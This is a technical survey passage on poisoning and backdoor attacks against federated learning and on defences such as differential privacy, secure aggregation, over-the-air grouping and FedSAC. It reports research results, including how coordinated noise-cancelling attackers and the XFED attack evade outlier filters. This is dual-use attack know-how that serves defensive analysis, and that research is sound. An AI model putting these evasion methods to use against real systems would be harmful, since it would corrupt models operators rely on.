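The noise hides much of the influence a client still has after clipping. With 100 clients and a clipping limit of 5, that influence is at most 0.05, as in the earlier model replacement example. If σ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in every parameter.

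That much noise also hides what the honest clients have learned. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 50, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 5. With 10,000 clients per round, the noise's length would be only 0.5. Central noise therefore suits a large federation of phones much better than a few NWDAFs.

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so it doesn't have to trust the server. If 100 clients each add as much noise as the server would have added, the sum of their updates contains ten times as much noise. A common method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which gives record-level privacy by having the client clip each record's gradient and add noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

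How well differential privacy protects against poisoning depends heavily on who adds the noise. A malicious client can't avoid clipping and noise that the server applies, but it can skip any step that runs on its own device.

### How the guarantee weakens with more attackers

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what the definition implies for data poisoning in ordinary, centralised training. They gave the attacker a cost, J, which falls as the attack succeeds. It could be, for example, the model's average error when measured against the attacker's false labels. If the attacker changes k records and δ is zero, then

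J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

To divide its cost by τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least (ln τ)/ε records:

| ε | Records needed to halve the cost | To cut it to a tenth | To cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are minimums, and a real attack may need many more poisoned records. But with ε at 5, the guarantee doesn't rule out a single record being enough. If δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker still, and enough poisoned records might reduce the cost to zero.

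The same calculation applies to malicious clients under client-level privacy. Each additional client multiplies the possible change in probability by e^ε. With ε at 1, ten colluding clients could change a probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the port scan example, five clients are enough to raise the limit from 1% to about 148%, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 100%. The allowance δ also grows, from 0.00001 to about 0.13 for ten clients.

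The guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack by ten clients, though the attack may still fail. With ε at 0.1, ten clients could raise the 1% chance to at most 2.7%, but a Sybil attacker with 100 fake clients would bring the factor back to 22,000.

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues gave the attacker all the training data and the training method, but not the random noise. Changing ten of 317 records in an artificial dataset did not bring the model much closer to the attacker's goal. They also attacked a model trained with an ε of 0.1 on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. By changing up to 100 records, the attacker could make the model lean towards classifying ten patients with spinal abnormalities as normal.

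None of these attacks did as much damage as the formula allows. Differential privacy may protect better than the formula guarantees, or stronger attacks may be possible. Ma and colleagues leave the question open.

### Predictions that no attack can change

Xie and colleagues extended this theory to federated learning and asked when a model's answer is certain to stay the same. Because training is random, they consider the average confidence of all the models that it could produce. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the most likely class and F₂ the average confidence in the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

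K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁·(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂·(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

If δ is negligible, K is ln(F₁/F₂)/(2ε). With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 and an ε of 1, K is 1.1, so the answer is safe from one malicious client. If ε could fall to 0.1 without affecting the confidences, K would be 11.0 and the answer would be safe from ten. But a lower ε requires more noise, which reduces the model's confidence. If the confidences fell to 0.55 and 0.45, K would be 1.0, and the answer would still be safe from only one malicious client.

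The formula covers any attack, including model poisoning, because the server does the clipping and adds the noise. Xie and colleagues tested it with 200 clients on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and birds, where guessing would score 50%. The certified accuracy in the table is the share of test pictures that the model would still classify correctly under any attack by the given number of clients. The measured accuracy is the lowest result under four real attacks, including Min-Max and flipped labels.

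| Malicious clients | Certified, ε = 0.77 | Certified, ε = 0.32 | Measured, ε = 0.77 | Measured, ε = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.65% | 48.5% | 88% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 21.85% | 87% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.35% | 86% | 83% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 82% |

The guarantee no longer held when 5% of the clients were malicious, but the model still resisted the attacks. Much of that resistance probably comes from clipping, because the backdoor and label-flipping attacks relied on enlarging their updates a hundredfold. With ten attackers, plain averaging scored 51% against label flipping. The trimmed mean, which offers no privacy, scored 87%, the same as the private method with an ε of 0.77. Against Min-Max, the private method scored 85% and the trimmed mean 81%.

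The private method also had an advantage in this comparison because it averaged the answers of 100 separately trained models. An operator would have to repeat the whole training in the same way to get the certificate, and each repetition uses the clients' data again, so the values of ε add up. In one example, Xie and colleagues trained 70 models with an ε of about 0.145 each. They could certify robustness against at most about four malicious clients, with 80% confidence, but the total ε was 10.15. With that total, one client's data could change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of more than 25,000.

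Accuracy suffers as well. In their main CIFAR-10 test, an ε of about 0.145 also allowed the largest number of malicious clients, but the average model's accuracy fell from 82% without noise to 64%. On the easier task of distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, the best ε was about 0.63 and accuracy was still 97%. With ten classes, they had to use larger values of ε to keep the models usable, so they could certify relatively few malicious clients. Non-IID data also reduced the number. Both results are discouraging for an intrusion detector that has to recognise many kinds of attack using data from very different base stations.

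Xie and colleagues proved the same results for record-level privacy, where K is the number of poisoned records. With an ε of about 0.4 on the handwritten digits, client-level privacy could withstand about five malicious clients, with roughly 1,250 poisoned records between them, while record-level privacy could withstand about 12 records. The record-level guarantee also requires malicious clients to poison only their data and run the prescribed training program, including the step that adds noise, and it no longer holds if malware controls the phone's software.

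### Clipping and noise against backdoors

Tests against backdoor attacks are more encouraging than the guarantees, although much of the benefit comes from clipping. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested known attacks on handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset. Clipping the updates considerably limited the attacks, and adding a little noise could weaken them further. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design the most harmful update that fits within the clipping limit, or spread the attack over many rounds.

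Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested these defences on other data and also tested local noise. On Reddit comments, one backdoor worked 62% of the time with clipping to a length of 10. Weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.015, lowered this to 57%, and local differential privacy with an ε of 1.7 lowered it to 45%.

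Weak noise of this kind reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is too small to give the clients reasonable privacy. Local noise does protect their privacy, but it can reduce accuracy much more. In another test by Naseri and colleagues, local noise with an ε of 2.5 cut the backdoor's success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for weak noise, but accuracy on the main task fell to 67%.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested client-level differential privacy against their model replacement attack. The backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Tighter clipping and stronger noise could stop it, but they also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did because the backdoored model was far from the shared one.

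### How noise can help an attacker

Local noise makes it harder for the server to limit the length of updates. Suppose each client clips its update to length 5 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each of a million parameters. The honest updates are then about 5,000 long. If the server enforced a limit of 5, it would shrink the honest clients' contributions to almost nothing, so it has to accept updates of about 5,000. A malicious client can skip the noise and use the whole length for poison, which can then be up to a thousand times as long as an honest client's update before noise.

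The same problem affects simple statistics. Suppose an operator asks a million phones whether they lost their connection today. To protect its user with an ε of 0.1, each phone sends the true answer with a probability of 52.5% and the opposite answer otherwise. Even if no phone lost its connection, about 475,000 would answer "yes", and the operator corrects for this:

estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − 0.475) / 0.05

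Now 1% of the phones are malicious and always answer "yes". The correction magnifies their effect, so the operator estimates, on average, that about 10% of phones lost their connection. The operator can't reject the malicious answers, because honest phones also send "yes" nearly half the time. With weaker privacy, at an ε of 1, the same attackers could raise the estimate to only 1.6%. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which attackers manipulated locally private statistics by interfering with the noise step.

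Noise also weakens the robust aggregation rules. An attacker's −20 is obvious among honest values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. But if every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 20, an honest client could easily send −20.

Differential privacy's noise weakens the guarantee for robust rules, because the squared error permitted by Allouah and colleagues' bound is proportional to the variance of the honest updates. In the million-parameter example, that variance is 500², or 250,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter adds 1,000,000. For a trimmed mean with five attackers among 100 clients, and leaving out constant factors as before, the permitted error grows from about 120 to about 270. The honest average has a length of only 250, so the attackers might cancel it completely without violating the bound.

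An operator therefore has to balance privacy, robustness and accuracy. Less noise would make the attackers easier to spot but protect the clients' data less. A smaller model would need less noise in total but might be less accurate.

### A test of attackers who hide in the noise

Li and colleagues tested backdoors in federated learning where honest clients used DP-SGD. They had 120 clients and picked 30 in each round, with 20% of these malicious in the main tests. Half of each malicious client's data carried the backdoor. They compared three kinds of attacker:

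- Some added the privacy noise honestly, as they would if they could change a phone's data but not its training software.
- Some skipped the noise and sent the poisoned update as it was.
- Some coordinated their noise so that it cancelled out when the server added up their updates. Li and colleagues call this attack RING.

Fung and colleagues foresaw the use of cancelling noise in 2018, as described earlier, but here the honest clients' noise helps hide it. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on non-IID images of handwritten digits with an ε of 5. DeepSight looks for models that behave unusually, and FreqFed breaks updates down into frequencies before clustering them.

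| Server's defence | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip the noise | Attackers' noise cancels out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Rates of about 11% probably mean that the backdoor failed, because about one digit in ten belongs to the target class anyway. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was between 88% and 92% in all these runs.

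Privacy noise alone barely weakened the backdoor here, even when the attackers added it honestly, which is consistent with the theory. If the clients share the dataset's 60,000 training images equally, each malicious client has about 250 poisoned records. With an ε of 5 per record, the guarantee places no useful limit on the influence of even one such client.

Skipping the noise made the attackers easier for FLAME and DeepSight to detect but helped them against Multi-Krum. Without noise, their updates were very similar to one another, while the noise pushed the honest updates far apart. Multi-Krum selects updates that are close to others, so it kept 98% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones.

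The coordinated attackers got past all the defences in the table. Each attacker's update looked about as noisy as an honest update, so FLAME kept 92% of the malicious updates and 44% of the honest ones. Across four datasets and six defences, the coordinated backdoor worked 90% of the time on average, compared with 58% when the attackers added the noise honestly and 52% when they added none.

Weaker privacy made it harder for the attackers to hide. When Li and colleagues raised ε from 5 to 10 on the digits, the coordinated attack's success rate fell from 100% to 14% under Multi-Krum and to 11% under FLAME. But attackers who didn't add the noise still succeeded against Multi-Krum.

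The coordinated attack also requires the attackers to take part in the same round, and it was less reliable when only 5% of clients were malicious. If there are only two attackers, they need exactly opposite noise, which some defences could detect. The results on text are weak evidence because the model classified tweets as positive or negative with only about 55% to 67% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

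Li and colleagues also looked for countermeasures. The server could set a tight deadline, because coordinating the noise takes the attackers extra time. In a mobile network, this would also exclude honest phones with slow processors or poor coverage. Randomly discarding updates stops some of the noise from cancelling out, but in their test it reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success.

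When the server also added strong noise, the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to 42%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give. Honest updates received noise twice, while the attackers' own noise had cancelled out.

If only the server adds noise, attackers have no client noise to imitate, and the server can inspect and clip the updates before adding the noise. Xie and colleagues suggest combining client-level privacy with robust aggregation, and argue that the privacy guarantee would still hold. The guarantee clearly covers anything the server does after adding the noise. A filter that runs before the noise is added needs a new privacy calculation, because changing one client's update can also change which other updates the filter keeps. Clients would also have to trust the server with their unprotected updates, which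 local noise is meant to avoid.

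## What if the server sees only the sum of the updates?

Clients can keep their updates private without adding noise if the edge server learns only the sum of the updates. FedAvg needs only that sum. But the robust rules, clustering and reference checks described so far all examine individual updates, so they can't work on the sum alone.

The usual remedy is to divide the clients into groups and give the server one sum per group. This works against a few attackers, but the groups have to be so small to work against many that the system loses most of the privacy or the saving in radio spectrum.

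### Secure aggregation hides updates on purpose

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. In a keyboard model, for example, the parameters for a rare word may change only if the user typed that word. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) cites attacks that can recover training images pixel by pixel from raw updates.

Secure aggregation prevents this with cryptography. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

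| Client | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7 − 3 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −7 + 12 | 6.1 |
| C | −20 | +3 − 12 | −29.0 |
| Sum | −17.9 | 0 | −17.9 |

The masks cancel out in the sum. Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so every masked value looks random and C's −20 doesn't stand out. If a phone loses coverage halfway through a round, its masks no longer cancel, and the remaining clients have to send extra messages to repair the sum.

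### Over-the-air computation hides them to save spectrum

If 50 devices send their updates one after another, they need 50 times as much radio time as one device. In over-the-air computation, they all transmit at once on the same frequency, and each encodes its value in the strength of its signal. For one parameter, the server receives

y = h₁·p₁·x₁ + h₂·p₂·x₂ + … + h_K·p_K·x_K + z

Here x₁ is the value from device 1, p₁ is how strongly the device transmits it, h₁ is how much of the signal survives the journey, K is the number of devices and z is radio noise. Each device usually measures its own channel and sets p to b/h, where b is a strength that every device can reach. The signals then arrive equally strong, and the equation becomes

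y = b·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) + z

The server divides by b·K to get the average. A device with a very weak channel usually does not transmit, because it would need too much power to match the others.

*Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (Zhu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of secure aggregation, since the server never receives an individual update. But the protection is weaker than with masks, because the server could give one device its own time slot and read that device's update.

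In the earlier example with four honest clients and an attacker who sends −20, the server receives only the total, which is −15.8 if there is no noise. Five clients that each sent −3.16 would have produced the same total. The server cannot take a median, compute the distances that Krum uses, or cluster the updates, because all three require the individual values.

The server can still test the new model on reference data and discard the whole round if the model gets worse. But an attacker who poisons every round could then stop the training.

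### What smaller groups cost

With groups, each group transmits in its own time or frequency slot, and the server applies a robust rule to the group sums. One attacker is enough to spoil its group's sum. Suppose 10 of 50 devices are malicious and the server forms 10 random groups of five. The chance that a group contains no attacker is

(40/50)·(39/49)·(38/48)·(37/47)·(36/46) ≈ 0.31

so about seven groups in ten contain at least one. If the attackers all push the same way, their seven groups outvote the three clean ones. The clean groups form a majority in only about one round in 280.

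Smaller groups are more often clean, but they use more slots and reveal more about each device. Zhu and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much information a sum of N updates gives the server about any one of them. For IID data without radio noise, it is

C·d/(N − 1) + (d/2)·ln(N/(N − 1))

where d is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary and C is a constant. Noise lowers the second term. For 50 devices with 10 attackers, the trade-off looks like this:

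| Devices per group | Slots per round | Chance that a group is clean | Leakage bound compared with one sum of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.80 | Server sees every update |
| 2 | 25 | 0.64 | 34 to 49 times as high |
| 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 11 to 12 times as high |
| 10 | 5 | 0.08 | About 5 times as high |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | The same |

Ten attackers can spoil at most ten groups, so having more than 20 groups guarantees a clean majority. For 50 devices, the largest equal groups that meet this condition are pairs. Pairing reduces the number of radio slots from 50 to 25, a modest saving given that summing all the updates together would need only one.

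Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, proposed ROTAF, which splits clients into random groups and combines the groups' updates using a geometric median. Their convergence proof requires fewer attackers than half the number of groups, so it doesn't cover 10 attackers in 10 groups. In their tests with 20 groups and IID data, ROTAF did almost as well when attackers sent random values as it did without an attack.

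Even with no attackers, a neural network trained on unevenly distributed (non-IID) handwritten digits reached only 66% accuracy, compared with 95% on IID data. Sifaou and Li raised the non-IID result to 94% by averaging randomly chosen group sums in threes before taking the median, as in bucketing. However, this also divides the number of attackers that the proof allows by three, so it allows only three attackers among 20 groups. The model still reached 96% with five attackers, but only under the mild copying attack described earlier.

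### Defences that keep a single group

*BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the devices in one group and changes only how strongly they transmit. When honest devices adjust their signals to arrive equally strong, those with good channels must lower their power to match the weakest. An attacker can ignore this and transmit at full power. In the paper's model, where all devices have similar channels and power limits, one attacker among 50 devices then counts for about as much as six honest ones.

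Their alternative is best effort voting, in which every honest device also transmits at full power. If attackers have no advantage in power or location, training can then work even when almost half the devices are malicious. In a simulation with ten devices and IID data, the usual method failed with four attackers, while best effort voting still learned, though more slowly. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by about 2%.

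Best effort voting makes the honest signals stronger but leaves the attackers' signals in the sum, so it depends on honest devices having most of the received signal strength, rather than being the majority. An attacker can gain influence by moving closer to the base station or using a stronger transmitter. Honest devices near the base station also gain influence, which could bias the model if their data differs from that of distant devices. Fan and colleagues left such non-IID data for future work.

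*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate a geometric median from sums alone. The server still improves its guess at the median step by step, but it broadcasts each guess and lets every device calculate its own weight, which is 1 divided by the distance between its model and the guess. All devices then send their weighted models and weights simultaneously, and the server divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the weights to get the next guess.

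In a simulation with 50 devices, this resisted flipped labels and reversed models almost as well as a geometric median computed without radio noise. But each device calculates its own weight, and a malicious one can lie. In the five-client example, if the current guess is 1.05, the attacker's −20 should get a weight of about 0.05, which gives a new guess of 1.03. If the attacker instead claims as much weight as the four honest clients together and has enough power to transmit it, the new guess is about −9.5. The simulation doesn't cover this attack, because Huang and colleagues' attackers changed their models but calculated their weights honestly.

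The repeated transmissions also use up much of the radio time that the method is meant to save. *One-Bit Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts 200 transmissions per round for this method with 50 devices, compared with 10 for ROTAF and one for the method it proposes.

In Yang and colleagues' method, each device sends only the sign of its update to each parameter, as +1 or −1. The signals add up in the air, and the sign of the total gives the majority vote. An attacker's −20 becomes −1, so four honest votes for +1 outweigh it. But an honest 5.0 also becomes +1, and the stadium's −2.5 is outvoted.

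A plain vote did poorly under attack in their tests, because honest devices often get the sign wrong when they train on small batches. Their proof requires

(1 − c)·(1 − q) > 1/2

where c is the share of malicious devices and q is the chance that an honest device votes the wrong way. With 40% malicious devices, honest ones have to be right more than five times in six. Yang and colleagues achieve this by giving each device several overlapping sets of data, letting it take a vote among its own sets first, and sending only the result. With 20 malicious devices among 50, the model learned to recognise digits about as well as a plain vote did without attackers.

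The server can hand out overlapping data only if it owns all of the data. That works in a data centre with wireless links, the setting Yang and colleagues studied, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning on customers' phones.

### FedSAC: putting the suspects in the same group

With random groups, a few attackers can spoil almost every sum. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, try to collect the attackers in as few groups as possible. Their method, FedSAC (federated learning with secure adaptive clustering), continually reassesses every device, in line with the "zero trust" principle in network security. Its groups are sets of devices that transmit together, not clusters of similar updates. Each round works like this:

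1. The server gives each device a reputation based on earlier rounds. A device gains points when the server accepts its group's sum and loses points when the server rejects it. The points also depend on the device's weight and on how much it contributed, which FedSAC estimates mainly from the length of its gradient.
2. The server treats the M devices with the lowest reputations as malicious and sets their weights to zero. M is the number of attackers it expects.
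3. It chooses weights for the other devices. Longer gradients and better channels raise a device's weight, while a fairness rule prevents the server from neglecting any device for long.
4. It divides each device's channel strength by its weight, sorts the devices by the result and cuts the list into equal groups. Dividing by a weight of zero puts the suspects at the end of the list, so they share a group.
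5. Each group transmits in its own slot.
6. The server calculates a reference gradient from a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust. It rejects any group whose sum has too low a cosine similarity with this reference, and adds up the rest.

Sorting by channel also reduces noise. The weakest device in a group limits how strongly the whole group can transmit, so it helps to keep weak devices together.

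The reputations start out unreliable. Suppose 40 devices, six of them malicious, form five random groups of eight, and the server correctly rejects every group with an attacker. The server will still reject an honest device's group in 72% of rounds. After ten rounds, on average about one of the 34 honest devices will have been grouped with an attacker every time, and its reputation will be as bad as the attackers'. Yao and colleagues argue that the server corrects such mistakes over time, because an attacker it has missed keeps losing reputation until it ranks among the suspects.

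That argument depends on the server rejecting attackers' groups more often than honest ones. The penalty for a rejection, a, also has to satisfy

(1 − p)/p < a ≤ (1 − q)/q

where p is the chance that the server rejects a group with an attacker, and q the chance that it rejects a clean group. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, any penalty above 0.25 and up to 9 will work. An attacker whose group sums usually pass the check makes p small, so the penalty has to be much larger.

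### How well FedSAC worked in simulation

Yao and colleagues simulated 40 devices between 150 and 500 metres from the server, six of them malicious. Each device held images of only one class, which made the data extremely non-IID. The researchers compared FedSAC with random grouping that used the same reference check, so the difference in results reflects FedSAC's choice of groups and weights.

| Images and attack | Gain in accuracy over random groups | Fewer rounds to match random groups |
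|---|---|---|
| Digits, reversed gradients | About 4.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed gradients | 6.2% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, random gradients | 7.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 5.9% | 54% |

On digits, FedSAC performed almost as well as training without attackers or noise. On CIFAR-10 it was clearly worse, which Yao and colleagues attribute partly to the unequal weights favouring some devices' data. Grouping by channel strength without adjusting the weights sometimes did worse on CIFAR-10 than random grouping. Honest devices whose channels resembled an attacker's kept ending up in its group, so the model learned too little from them.

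More attackers reduced accuracy under every method, but only slightly under FedSAC and steeply with random groups or groups based on channel strength alone. When Yao and colleagues worsened signal quality on the digit task by lowering the transmit power, accuracy fell considerably with random groups and much less under FedSAC. At high power, where noise hardly matters, FedSAC's advantage came mainly from its weights.

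FedSAC also needs fewer slots. For the same total transmission time, it did best with two groups, while random grouping did best with five. With 40 devices and six attackers, a random split into two equal groups would leave one group free of attackers in only about 2% of rounds. FedSAC can put all six attackers in one group and keep them out of the other, though it also discards the updates from the 14 honest devices in the attackers' group.

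| Scheme | Transmissions per round | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: full power | 1 | Honest devices providing most of the signal strength |
| Huang and colleagues: geometric median | About 200 | Devices calculating their own weights honestly |
| Yang and colleagues: one-bit voting | 1 | The server owning the training data |
| Sifaou and Li: random groups | One per group | More than twice as many groups as attackers |
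| FedSAC | One per group; two worked best | Clean reference data and an estimate of the number of attackers |

FedSAC's reference data has the limits described earlier, and a gap in it can now exclude a whole group instead of one device. Yao and colleagues simulated only crude attacks and did not test backdoors. If one update in a group is backdoored, the group's sum may still point in nearly the same direction as the reference, so its members would gain reputation. FedSAC also relies on each device to report the length of its own gradient, and a malicious device can lie about that.

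Every scheme that uses groups also has a problem over radio, because the channel does not stop a malicious device from transmitting outside its own group's slot. ROTAF and FedSAC both assume that such a device keeps to its slot. A device that transmits in every slot could spoil every sum, however carefully the server has chosen the groups. A base station with several antennas might be able to locate the device, but neither scheme includes that check.

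### Proving that a hidden update is acceptable

With digital secure aggregation, a client can prove facts about its update, such as that its length is within a limit, without revealing the update. The client first sends a commitment, which locks in the update but keeps it hidden, and then a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update is within the limit. The server checks the proof, checks that the masked update matches the commitment, and excludes clients that fail. This restores norm clipping's protection against oversized updates, although the server rejects long updates instead of shortening them.

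The proof requires a small device to send a lot of data and do a lot of computation. Suppose the client makes a separate commitment to each parameter, and each commitment takes 32 bytes, a common size. A model with a million parameters then needs 32 megabytes of commitments, compared with 4 megabytes for the update itself at 4 bytes per parameter. The client also has to perform at least a million cryptographic operations per round. More compact designs send less data but still require heavy computation. Nath and Kasyap warn that such proofs can be impractical for edge devices with limited resources.

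A valid length proof also doesn't restrict the update's direction. In the earlier million-parameter example, the honest average has length 250, but individual honest updates are about 559 long, so the limit must be at least that high. If 20 of 100 clients send updates of length 559 pointing directly opposite the honest average, the combined update shrinks to 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 559 ≈ 88. Training moves at about a third of its normal speed, although every client has passed the check. A small backdoor would also pass, as would an update from honest training on false labels.

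The server and clients can instead apply a robust rule to updates that are encrypted or split into shares. Addition is relatively fast on such updates, but Krum also needs multiplications to measure distances, and a median needs comparisons. With 100 clients and a million parameters, Krum is already slow without encryption.

Communication can be an even bigger obstacle. In a simple version, each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to every other client. If each share is as large as the update, each of the 100 clients sends about 400 megabytes per round, which takes over a minute at 50 megabits per second. That might be acceptable for a few NWDAFs in data centres, but not for a battery-powered sensor. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues say the overheads of such methods are often prohibitive. They mix data with random noise into coded shares and combine this with existing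 robust rules. The system can reconstruct an approximate result from the shares even if some nodes never reply.

Even when the calculation succeeds, the rule still has the same limits, so an encrypted Krum still discards the honest value of 5.0. These methods also don't carry over directly to over-the-air computation, because a device could prove that one update is acceptable and then transmit a different signal.

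### Clustered secure aggregation

Grouping works with cryptography as well as radio. Nath and Kasyap apply it to quantum secure aggregation, in which clients share a set of entangled quantum bits. Each client encodes a parameter by rotating its own quantum bit, and the rotations add up in the shared state. The server estimates the total by measuring many copies of this state, without learning any single rotation.

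In existing designs, all the clients share one entangled state, which becomes exponentially less accurate as the number of clients grows. Nath and Kasyap consider this infeasible for large federations, for example with more than 50 clients. CQSA therefore shuffles the clients every round into clusters of four or five, each with its own small entangled state. In simulations with quantum noise, the small states stayed more accurate than one large state. The server also gets several sums, which it can compare using Krum, a median or FLTrust.

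The encoding gives attackers a new way to interfere. To keep the rotations within range, each client reports the largest value in its update, and the server scales everyone's values by the highest report. If honest values go up to 1 and one attacker reports 1,000, all the honest rotations become a thousand times smaller. The server would then need about a million times as many measurements to estimate the honest values as accurately. It could cap the reported values, but would have to choose the cap without seeing the updates.

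Ordinary masks can also produce one sum per cluster, so an operator doesn't need quantum hardware to use clusters. With either technology, random clusters of four keep most sums free of malicious updates, on average, only if fewer than about 16% of the clients are malicious. For clusters of five, the limit is about 13%.

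## How do the defences compare in the same tests, and how realistic are the tests?

Most of the results above come from teams that tested their own defences, using different data, attacks and numbers of clients. A fair comparison requires testing every defence against the same attacks, which Mouri and colleagues did in April 2026 using a new attack called XFED. FLTrust, which checks updates against trusted data, did best by a wide margin. FLAME, which clusters and clips the updates and adds noise, did much worse than simply taking the median of the updates.

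The comparison assumes that the attacker controls 20% of the clients. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could control that many. Most of the tests also use small images instead of network data.

### An attack that needs no coordination

In most strong model poisoning attacks, the malicious clients share information and agree on an update in every round. In XFED, each malicious client works alone. It has access to its own data and the shared models it has received, but not to the server's rule or any other client's update.

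A compromised client first trains honestly, then moves its model's parameters towards zero in proportion to their size. A second variant moves them all by the same amount and usually does less harm. Every client starts the round from the same shared model, so the trained models are very similar, and the compromised clients shift their models in nearly the same direction without coordinating.

The client decides how far its update should deviate by looking at how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds. Those changes came from updates the server accepted, so they suggest how large a deviation it will accept again. The client takes the median change and adds a safety margin, which is a multiple of the changes' typical spread.

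### Results on six datasets

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on four image datasets, on customers' purchases (Purchase-100) and on movements recorded by smartphones (HAR). The tests used 30 to 200 clients, 20% of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost to the stronger variant, averaged over the last tenth of the rounds. The Fashion-MNIST figures are for the simpler of two networks.

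| Server's rule | MNIST | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase-100 | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedAvg's accuracy without an attack* | *95%* | *76%* | *85%* | *87%* | *75%* | *97%* |
| FedAvg | 81 | 25 | 43 | 77 | 68 | 60 |
| FLAME | 79 | 66 | 44 | 68 | 53 | 56 |
| FoolsGold | 36 | 7 | 10 | 54 | 56 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 22 | 12 | 51 | 43 | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 22 | 10 | 22 | 17 | 10 |
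| Median | 12 | 22 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 12 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93% to 14% with FLAME and from 95% to 82% with the median. The median also beat FLAME on the other five datasets, with the second Fashion-MNIST network, and in larger federations of 10,000 and 50,000 clients, where the server picked 1% of clients each round.

The median lost 36 points on Purchase-100 and 45 in the 10,000-client version of the same task. Multi-Krum was the most consistent of the rules that don't need trusted data, but it still lost 40 points with 10,000 clients. Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum for operators without a reference dataset if fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

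The result seems to hold for non-IID data too. On HAR, which is naturally non-IID because each client is a different person, FLAME lost 56 points and the median lost 12. Mouri and colleagues also divided MNIST and Purchase-100 more and more unevenly among the clients, and report that XFED remained highly effective against FLAME throughout. On Purchase-100, the loss in points shrank as the data became more uneven, because the model was less accurate to begin with.

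### Why the median did better than FLAME

Mouri and colleagues explain that FLAME and similar defences filter out outliers, while XFED keeps each update just inside the normal range. An update that passes such a filter enters the average largely intact. The median limits every client's influence on every parameter, without relying on a threshold.

Suppose 20 of 100 clients each send a value below all the honest ones. The median moves from the middle of the 80 honest values to about the 30th from the bottom. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, that is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, however low the attackers' values are. The average moves by a fifth of the distance between the attackers' values and the honest average, so if that distance is five standard deviations, the average moves by one standard deviation.

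The effect of the safety margin supports this explanation. The table shows the points lost on MNIST with three different margins:

| Server's rule | No margin | Standard margin (4) | Excessive margin (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 34 | 79 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 4 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Median | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| FedAvg | 25 | 81 | 10 |

FLAME stopped the attack almost completely when the malicious updates deviated greatly, but failed when they deviated moderately. The median lost about the same in both cases. FedAvg's result with the excessive margin is puzzling, because a plain average has no filter, so larger deviations should do more harm. The paper doesn't explain this result.

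A filter can also make matters worse by discarding honest updates. If the server rejects updates from 40 of the 80 honest clients and keeps those from all 20 attackers, the malicious share of updates rises from 20% to 33%. This may be why FLAME lost more points than FedAvg in five of the nine comparisons.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Mouri and colleagues designed the attack themselves to get past outlier filters. Against their weaker variant, however, FLAME lost fewer points than the median in seven of the nine comparisons. On EMNIST, it lost 5 points while the median lost 71. But an attacker would choose the variant that works best against the server's rule, and by that standard the median still did better than FLAME in eight of the nine.

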